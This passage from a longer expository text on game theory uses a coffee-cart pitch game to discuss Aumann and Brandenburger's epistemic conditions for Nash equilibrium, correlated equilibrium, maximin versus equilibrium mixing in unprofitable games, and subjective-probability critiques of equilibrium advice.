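Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what else rational players need to know to reach an equilibrium. Their simplest result is that if both players are rational and each knows the other's actual choice, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. No pair of fixed pitches is an equilibrium in the cart game, so Ines and Paul can't both be rational and both know where the other will be.

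Their main result for two players is about beliefs. A player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities they give to the other's actions. A player is *rational* if their action maximises expected payoff given their conjecture, and *knows* something if they give it probability 1. Something is *mutually known* if both players know it, whether or not they know that the other does. The theorem is:

*Suppose that both players' payoffs, the rationality of both players and both conjectures are mutually known. Then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, with Paul's conjecture about Ines as her mixed strategy and Ines's conjecture about Paul as his.*

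To prove this, suppose Paul gives a positive probability to Ines going to B. He knows her payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational, so B must be a best response to her conjecture, as must any other pitch where he thinks she might go. By the same reasoning, every pitch where she thinks he might go is a best response to his conjecture. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

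In the uneven example, this means that both conjectures must be (1/5, 7/15, 1/3). To see why no others work, suppose Ines thinks Paul is equally likely to be at each pitch. Her only best response is then B. If Paul knows all this, he must be certain that she will go to B, so he goes to C. If Ines knows that he is certain of this, she must be certain that he will go to C, which contradicts the assumption that she thinks all three pitches are equally likely.

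A player whose conjecture is close to the equilibrium mix can still have a single best response. Suppose Ines gives Paul's three pitches probabilities of 21%, 46% and 33%, each within about a percentage point of the equilibrium mix. She expects 1.12 from A, 1.17 from B and 1.13 from C. B is her only best response, and if Paul knows her conjecture, he must again be certain that she will choose it.

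Rationality connects each player's action with that player's own beliefs, but it doesn't connect Ines's beliefs with Paul's, so the theorem has to assume that each knows exactly what the other believes. To show how someone could know this, Aumann and Brandenburger offer the example of a customer buying a car, though they don't want to make too much of it. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and if the customer knows these statistics, she knows what he expects of her. A published record of where coffee sellers go could also give players this knowledge, but that knowledge would come from data about other sellers, not from reasoning about the game.

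The theorem needs less knowledge in one respect than many game theorists had expected. Tan and Werlang had earlier assumed common knowledge of the payoffs, rationality and conjectures, but mutual knowledge is enough. Each player must know these things, including the others' beliefs, but need not know that the others know them. Common knowledge of rationality requires every further level of knowledge about rationality, yet it excludes nothing in the cart game.

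The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because two players can hold equilibrium beliefs by accident. They also don't determine which pitches the sellers choose in a single meeting. If both conjectures match the equilibrium mix, every pitch is a best response for both sellers, so any of the nine pairs of pitches may occur.

### Would the same starting beliefs be enough?

Instead of assuming that players know each other's beliefs, we could assume that equally rational people with the same information hold the same beliefs, and disagree only because they have seen different things. This is arguably more natural, and game theorists call it the common prior assumption. Aumann showed in 1987 that if players share a common prior and are rational in every possible situation, they play a correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

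In the even example, suppose a park warden shuffles six cards, one for each way of putting the sellers at different pitches, draws one and tells each seller only their own pitch. This produces the correlated equilibrium described earlier, in which neither seller gains by moving to another pitch.

Here the sellers start with the same beliefs, and their rationality is common knowledge. But if the warden sends Ines to B, she doesn't know Paul's conjecture, because he thinks she is at B or C if he is at A, and at A or B if he is at C. So the theorem's condition isn't met. Its conclusion doesn't hold either, since the sellers avoid each other every time, which they would not do in the Nash equilibrium.

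### Can the fear of a leak select the equilibrium?

In zero-sum games, a small doubt about whether choices are secret can lead players to equilibrium when common knowledge of rationality alone can't. *Rationalizability and Observability* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2018) studies players who choose at the same time but may suspect that one player will see the other's choice first. They may also suspect that the other player suspects this, and so on.

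One of their examples has the following payoffs for Ann, and Bob loses whatever she wins:

| Ann's action | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses centre | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The only equilibrium is middle and centre, but every action is rationalizable. Top is Ann's best response to left, left is Bob's best response to bottom, bottom is Ann's best response to right, and right is Bob's best response to top. Luce and Raiffa had worried that this kind of reasoning could continue until "all strategy choices appear to be equally reasonable".

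Suppose Ann believes that Bob will see her choice. Top and bottom would each earn her −2, so she chooses middle, which earns 0. If Bob thinks that Ann believes he will see her choice, he expects middle and chooses centre, even if he knows that he will not see it. If Ann thinks that Bob has this belief about her, she expects centre and chooses middle. The argument can continue through any number of levels of belief about the other player's beliefs. Both players may know that Bob will not see Ann's choice, and know that the other knows it, and still have only one rational choice because of a doubt many levels up.

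Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove a result for zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in fixed choices and no ties that complicate the best responses. For almost all beliefs the players could have about whether their choices will leak, rationality and common belief in rationality leave each player with only the maximin action, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. They don't claim that people really reason through so many levels of belief about each other.

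Rock-Paper-Scissors has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so this result does not cover it directly. Penta and Zuazo-Garin handle such games by adding the maximin mix as an extra action, which here means rolling a die to choose a move. The opponent may learn that the player will roll, but not the result. Rolling earns 0 on average against everything. Suppose the opponent has a 1% chance of learning the player's action before moving, and otherwise rolls too. Rock, Paper and Scissors then each earn −0.01 on average, so the player is no longer indifferent and strictly prefers to roll. Penta and Zuazo-Garin report that the maximin mix is again the only prediction that holds under all such doubts about leaks. This revives von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea that a good strategy should withstand discovery.

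The cart game is not zero-sum, and a leak can help the player whose plans get out. Suppose that in the even example, Paul learns that Ines will go to A with probability 0.65 and to B with probability 0.35. He expects 0.35 from A, 1.30 from B and 1.35 from C, so he goes to C. Ines then earns 2 when she is at A and 1 when she is at B, an average of 1.65. If she had used the equilibrium mix and Paul had learned of it, she would have averaged only 1. A coffee seller who expected a leak would therefore have a reason to abandon the equilibrium mix.

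## Is the equilibrium mix good advice against a real opponent?

Being rational doesn't require Ines to play the equilibrium mix, but the mix could still be good advice for someone who has to choose a pitch and knows little about her opponent. It is easiest to defend in zero-sum games, where it guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever the opponent does.

### Safety and profit in Rock-Paper-Scissors

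In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who chooses each action with probability one third is equally likely to win, tie or lose, whatever the opponent does. The expected payoff is therefore 0, even against a program that has studied the player's whole record. Levitt, List and Reiley find intuitive appeal in the idea that players need to randomise so that their opponents can't exploit them.

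But the mix also earns 0 against someone who plays Rock every time. Suppose an opponent plays Rock 40% of the time and the other two actions 30% each. Always playing Paper then wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.1 a round, while equal mixing still earns nothing. Players in the Facebook data could have won more by exploiting habits like this.

Playing Paper every time is risky, however. If the opponent anticipates it and plays Scissors, the player loses 1, as much as Paper is expected to earn in ten rounds. Paper is worth playing only if the chance that the opponent has anticipated it is below 1/11, or about 9%. The same threshold applies to a player who mixes equally in nine rounds out of ten and plays Paper in the tenth, because the expected gain against the biased opponent falls to 0.01 a round and the possible loss to 0.1.

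The player also has to be sure that the bias exists. A 40% share of Rock is two standard errors above a third only after about 200 rounds. Even then, the opponent may be overplaying Rock deliberately. Every action has an expected payoff of 0 against someone who mixes equally, so the opponent can overplay Rock for as long as they like without doing worse, then switch to Scissors once the player starts to answer with Paper. A player who watches the results can limit the damage by going back to equal mixing after a few losses.

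### Why the guarantee fails in the cart game

A player's equilibrium mix makes the opponent's actions equally good for the opponent. In a zero-sum game, those actions are then equally good for the player who mixes, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The cart game is not zero-sum, so Ines can make Paul's pitches equally profitable for him while her own profit still depends on which pitch he chooses.

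In the even example she is safe anyway, because each column of the table adds up to 3, and equal mixing earns her 1 wherever Paul goes. The uneven example is different. If Ines uses the equilibrium mix (1/5, 7/15, 1/3), then on average she earns:

- 4 × 7/15 + 1 × 1/3 = 33/15 if Paul is at A
- 1 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 = 13/15 if he is at B
- 2 × 1/5 + 1 × 7/15 = 13/15 if he is at C

Her equilibrium payoff of 17/15 is the average of these numbers when Paul also uses the equilibrium mix. If he never goes to A, she gets only 13/15.

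Ines's safest mix gives her the same average payoff wherever Paul goes. If she chooses A, B and C with probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃, she earns an average of 4y₂ + y₃ when he is at A, y₁ + 2y₃ when he is at B and 2y₁ + y₂ when he is at C. Her payoffs against B and C are equal if 2y₃ = y₁ + y₂, and since the probabilities sum to 1, y₃ must be 1/3. Her payoffs against A and C are then equal if 3y₂ + 1/3 = 2y₁. Substituting y₁ = 2/3 − y₂ gives y₂ = 1/5 and y₁ = 7/15.

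The mix (7/15, 1/5, 1/3), which came up earlier as the result of equalising the wrong player's payoffs, earns Ines exactly 17/15 whatever Paul does. It is her maximin mix, because no other mix guarantees as much. If Paul uses his equilibrium mix, every strategy of hers averages 17/15, so a strategy that earned more than that against one of his pitches would have to earn less against another.

A player never earns less in equilibrium than she can guarantee herself, but Ines earns no more than that, and she has to take a risk to get her equilibrium payoff. Under von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the most a player can guarantee is also the lowest payoff to which a hostile opponent can hold her. Paul's equilibrium mix holds Ines to 17/15, so he would use the same mix if his only aim were to keep her profits down.

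The equilibrium mix becomes riskier as B's payoff against A grows. If B earns 9 against A instead of 4, the equilibrium payoff rises to 37/30. The maximin mix still guarantees that payoff, but the equilibrium mix can earn as little as 23/30.

### Should the sellers play safe?

Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable", because the players can guarantee themselves their equilibrium payoffs without using their equilibrium strategies. In an example from 1964, a player's equilibrium strategy earns 1.5 in equilibrium but can earn as little as 0.4, while the maximin strategy guarantees 1.5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven trace the debate in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026). Harsanyi defended maximin as the rational choice in such games in 1966 and 1977. Aumann and Maschler also leaned towards maximin in 1972, and Aumann later found it "hard to see why the players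 would use their equilibrium strategies".

*The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games* (Holler, 1990) gives a general result on this puzzle for games where each player has two actions, and Pruzhansky (2011) extended the analysis to larger games whose equilibrium uses every action. The derivation above shows why the puzzle is common. If a mix gives a player the same payoff against every action the opponent can take, that payoff must be the equilibrium payoff, because that is what the mix earns against the opponent's equilibrium mix.

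Maximin is also more practical because Ines can calculate it from her own payoffs alone, whereas she needs to know Paul's to calculate her equilibrium mix.

The standard reply is that maximin can't be the right advice for both sellers. B is the best reply to the maximin mix, so if Paul uses it, Ines should go to B every morning and earn 2.2 instead of 1.13. Paul has the same reason to abandon the mix if he expects her to use it. And if he expects her at B, he should go to C, which leaves her with 1, less than she could have guaranteed. The equilibrium mix avoids this problem because neither seller can gain by abandoning it while the other uses it. Both recommendations are flawed, and the choice between them depends on whether Ines cares more about protecting herself from a wrong guess about Paul or about having advice that still makes sense when he follows it too.

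Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare people who always follow the maximin rule with people who always follow the equilibrium rule. In the uneven example, a maximin player earns 17/15 against any opponent. An equilibrium player earns 17/15 against another equilibrium player but 67/45, or about 1.49, against a maximin player. So in such a population, an equilibrium player never earns less than a maximin player would, and earns more when the opponent plays maximin.

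Maximin players can earn more than players who use the equilibrium mix. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games, two maximin players earn 6.125 each, while two equilibrium players earn 5.75 each. When the two types meet, the maximin player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that games in which maximin is better for both players than every equilibrium are not rare, because the advantage generally survives small changes to the payoffs.

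A change to the uneven example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rival at A blocks the delivery road and costs the other seller 8, while a rival at B or C brings in extra visitors worth 2:

| Own action | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | 3 | 4 |
| B | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −7 | 4 | 2 |

Within each column, every payoff has changed by the same amount, so the equilibrium mix is still (1/5, 7/15, 1/3). The equilibrium payoff also happens to stay at 17/15. But a cautious seller now worries only about a rival at A, and goes to B every time to limit the loss to 4. Two cautious sellers meet at B and earn 2 each, well above the equilibrium payoff, though either could earn 4 by moving to C. Whether cautious sellers earn more than the equilibrium payoff therefore depends on numbers that don't affect the equilibrium mix.

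In *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), Aumann and Maschler give examples that they believe cast doubt on the usual conclusion that players in zero-sum games with several moves do well to follow their minimax strategies. In zero-sum games, these are the same as maximin strategies.

### What people do when safety costs nothing

Experiments support the doubts about equilibrium more than they support maximin. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) tested two such games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game.

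In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had people play against a computer that used its equilibrium mix. In a zero-sum game, only a minority played their own equilibrium strategy, and more people chose their actions about equally often. In an unprofitable game, more people played the safe strategy, a single action, than the equilibrium mix.

These players gave up no expected payoff. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, a strategy that guarantees the equilibrium payoff earns exactly that payoff, and so does any mix of the actions used in equilibrium. Expected payoffs therefore gave these players no reason to choose one of these strategies over another, so their choices in the experiment reflect other preferences, and many of them preferred something simple or safe.

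### Beliefs about the opponent

Both recommendations so far ignore what Ines thinks Paul will do. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that a player should start there, assigning a personal probability to each of the opponent's actions and then choosing the action with the highest expected payoff. Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* contains a blunter version of the same view, in which other people's behaviour is part of the outer world, like the weather, and the rational thing is to maximise expected utility, "and that's it".

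*Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Levi, 1998) summarizes Kadane and Larkey as holding that no standard of rationality tells a player which probabilities to choose. Whether Paul is rational, and whether he thinks Ines is, are questions of fact, and Ines should use all the evidence she has about how he has behaved. If both players do this, they may not end up in equilibrium. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) report that DeGroot and Kadane reached a similar conclusion in 1983 about players who move in sequence.

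On this view, a player with definite beliefs picks the best response whether or not the game is zero-sum, so that distinction matters little. Repetition matters much more, because earlier rounds are evidence about the opponent.

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that Kadane and Larkey were throwing away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Solution concepts such as equilibrium are attempts to work out what follows from that information. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality from each other.

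Aumann sided with Harsanyi. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), he objects that Kadane and Larkey ignore how other players reason about the player forming the beliefs. Paul tries to guess where Ines will park, unlike the weather, which doesn't depend on whether she brings an umbrella. But Sugden (1991) notes a problem in game theory itself, which requires players to treat an opponent's choice as a fact of nature while knowing that the opponent is as rational as they are.

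### With and without a record

The two sides disagree least when Ines knows a lot about Paul. Suppose that over 300 mornings in the uneven example, he has gone to A 30% of the time, to B 40% and to C 30%. If he continues like this, she can expect 1.0 from A, 1.5 from B and 1.1 from C.

| Ines's strategy | Paul keeps to his record | Paul foresees her strategy and best-responds | Lowest possible average |
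|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Equilibrium mix | 1.27 | 0.87 to 2.20 | 0.87 |
| Maximin mix | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The middle column gives a range of outcomes for the equilibrium mix because the mix makes all three pitches equally good for Paul, so he might go to any of them.

Kadane and Larkey would advise Ines to choose B unless she had evidence that Paul was about to change how he plays. Harsanyi's position allows this, because the record suggests that Paul isn't following any equilibrium. But Harsanyi would also want her to ask why Paul chose those proportions and what he expects her to do next. If Paul can see her record too, he will probably respond if she keeps choosing B for long.

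That risk is smaller than in Rock-Paper-Scissors, because Paul is trying to earn more himself, not to hurt her. His best response to B is C, which still leaves her with 1. Going to B is better than playing safe as long as the chance that he has foreseen it is below 11/15, or about 73%. Against the player who chose Rock 40% of the time, the corresponding limit was 9%.

When Ines knows nothing about Paul, the disagreement is much sharper. Under Kadane and Larkey's approach, she might think Paul is equally likely to be at each of the three pitches and go to B, or she might have a hunch that he will be at B, and so go to C herself. Neither belief is irrational by their standard. If she wants a better belief, she should find out how people in general behave in such games. Experiments on level-k models or on habits after a loss are the right kind of evidence.

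Harsanyi would start from Paul's rationality, but it is unclear what that implies in this game. If rational players use the equilibrium mix, all of Ines's pitches earn the same and she has no reason to prefer one. If they use the maximin mix, as Harsanyi recommended for unprofitable games, she should go to B, and so should Paul. As the previous section explained, rationality and common knowledge of it don't determine what the sellers should believe. Harsanyi is right that Ines should take Paul's reasoning into account, but Kadane and Larkey's main point still holds, because Paul's reasoning alone doesn't give her a probability for each pitch.

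### What a mediator can achieve

So far each seller has had to choose alone. Aumann showed in 1974 that players can sometimes do better if chance events link their choices, as the warden's six cards do. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody has to obey the mediator (here the warden), so the probabilities must make obeying each player's best choice.

In symbols, let p(*j*, *k*) be the probability that the mediator sends Ines to pitch *j* and Paul to pitch *k*, and let u(*j*, *k*) be what she earns there. For every pitch *j* that she might hear and every alternative *q*, the probabilities must satisfy

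Σₖ p(*j*, *k*) [u(*j*, *k*) − u(*q*, *k*)] ≥ 0,

and the same must hold for Paul. The sum compares obeying with switching to *q*, given what her instruction reveals about his.

The warden's six cards, one for each way of keeping the sellers apart in the even example, pass this test whichever pitch Ines hears:

| Ines hears | She expects from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.5** | 0.5 | 1 |
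| B | 1 | **1.5** | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | **1.5** |

Obeying is always best, and each seller averages 1.5 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1. No arrangement could give both of them more, because together they never earn more than 3.

The warden has to tell each seller their pitch in private. If he announced both pitches aloud, the seller with the smaller share would move. A traffic light works in public because it picks between two outcomes that both drivers want to keep, and the cart game has no such outcome. The arrangement works only because a seller who hears "B" doesn't know whether the other is at A, in which case staying at B earns 2, or at C, in which case it earns 1.

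The same six cards fail in the uneven example. A seller who hears "C" expects 1.5 from obeying but 2 from going to B, because there is a 50% chance that the other is at A and B now earns 4 there. The warden can repair the scheme by making some pairs more likely than others. One solution is a deck of 18 cards:

- 4 cards for each of the two ways of using A and B
- 3 cards for each of the two ways of using B and C
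- 2 cards for each of the two ways of using A and C

A seller who hears "C" expects the other to be at A with probability 2/5, and earns 1.6 on average from either C or B. After "A", the seller averages 4/3 from either A or C, and after "B", obeying is clearly best. Disobeying therefore never raises a seller's average earnings. Each seller averages 35/18, or about 1.94, compared with 17/15 in equilibrium. This is the highest average that both sellers can reach in any correlated equilibrium. The ties make the scheme fragile, but the warden can remove them by slightly changing the numbers of cards.

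A mediator doesn't help in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Aumann notes that in two-player zero-sum games, correlation adds nothing beyond combinations of the players' optimal strategies. *Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) defines a broader class of games with a special payoff structure and shows that it contains all the games in which correlation can't improve on an equilibrium that uses every action. The cart game is outside this class because the six cards do improve on its equilibrium.

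Correlation can also beat an equilibrium in fixed choices. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, give an example from Aumann, who based it on one by Moulin and Vial. It multiplies the payoffs of the even example by five and adds a fourth action, which earns 7 against itself and gives both players 6 against any of the others. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose the new action and earn 7, but the six cards give them 7.5.

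Nau and McCardle use correlated equilibrium to answer Kadane and Larkey. They imagine an outsider who offers the players bets on their own choices, and ask which outcomes would never let the outsider profit from the group without risk. These are exactly the outcomes that have a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The test rules out no choices in the cart games, because the ordinary equilibrium mix is itself a correlated equilibrium and gives all nine pairs of pitches a positive probability. In other games, it rules out some choices that rationalizability allows.

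Aumann's argument from the previous section, that rational players will be in a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator, depends on the common prior assumption, which Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls controversial. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that rational players must be in a correlated equilibrium. Players can still use correlated equilibrium in practice without settling this dispute. If Ines and Paul can find a warden they trust, they should hand him the cards. Without one, partners who meet repeatedly can get part of the benefit by reacting to each other, as Friedman and colleagues' players did.

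### Equilibrium as a measuring rod

Researchers can use the equilibrium mix to describe data without recommending it to anyone. The payoff table alone determines the proportions, so researchers who study the same game measure departures from the same point. Quantal response and level-k models usually predict better, but their predictions depend on the estimated precision or the assumed level-0 behaviour.

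The equilibrium mix can be a useful reference point even when it predicts play poorly. The experiment in *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* let people choose probabilities directly, which leaves no doubt about whether they were trying to mix. Their choices were far from both the equilibrium mix and the maximin mix, while quantal response equilibrium predicted the averages well. We need to know the equilibrium mix to describe this result, but we don't have to believe that the players should have chosen it.

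However, distance from equilibrium does not measure irrationality. In the uneven example, a careless seller who goes to each pitch a third of the time is 0.19 from the equilibrium mix, by the straight-line distance that Zhang and colleagues used. A cautious seller who plays the maximin mix is twice as far, at 0.38. A seller who has studied Paul's record and always goes to B is 0.66 away, yet she earns the most of the three against that record.

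Departing from equilibrium does not have to make people poorer, either. As calculated earlier, two sellers who both mix equally earn more than they would in equilibrium, although either could gain another 4/9 by switching to B. That possible gain measures a missed opportunity better than how far the seller's probabilities are from equilibrium, but its size depends on what the other seller does, and it is a missed opportunity only if the seller could have known that.
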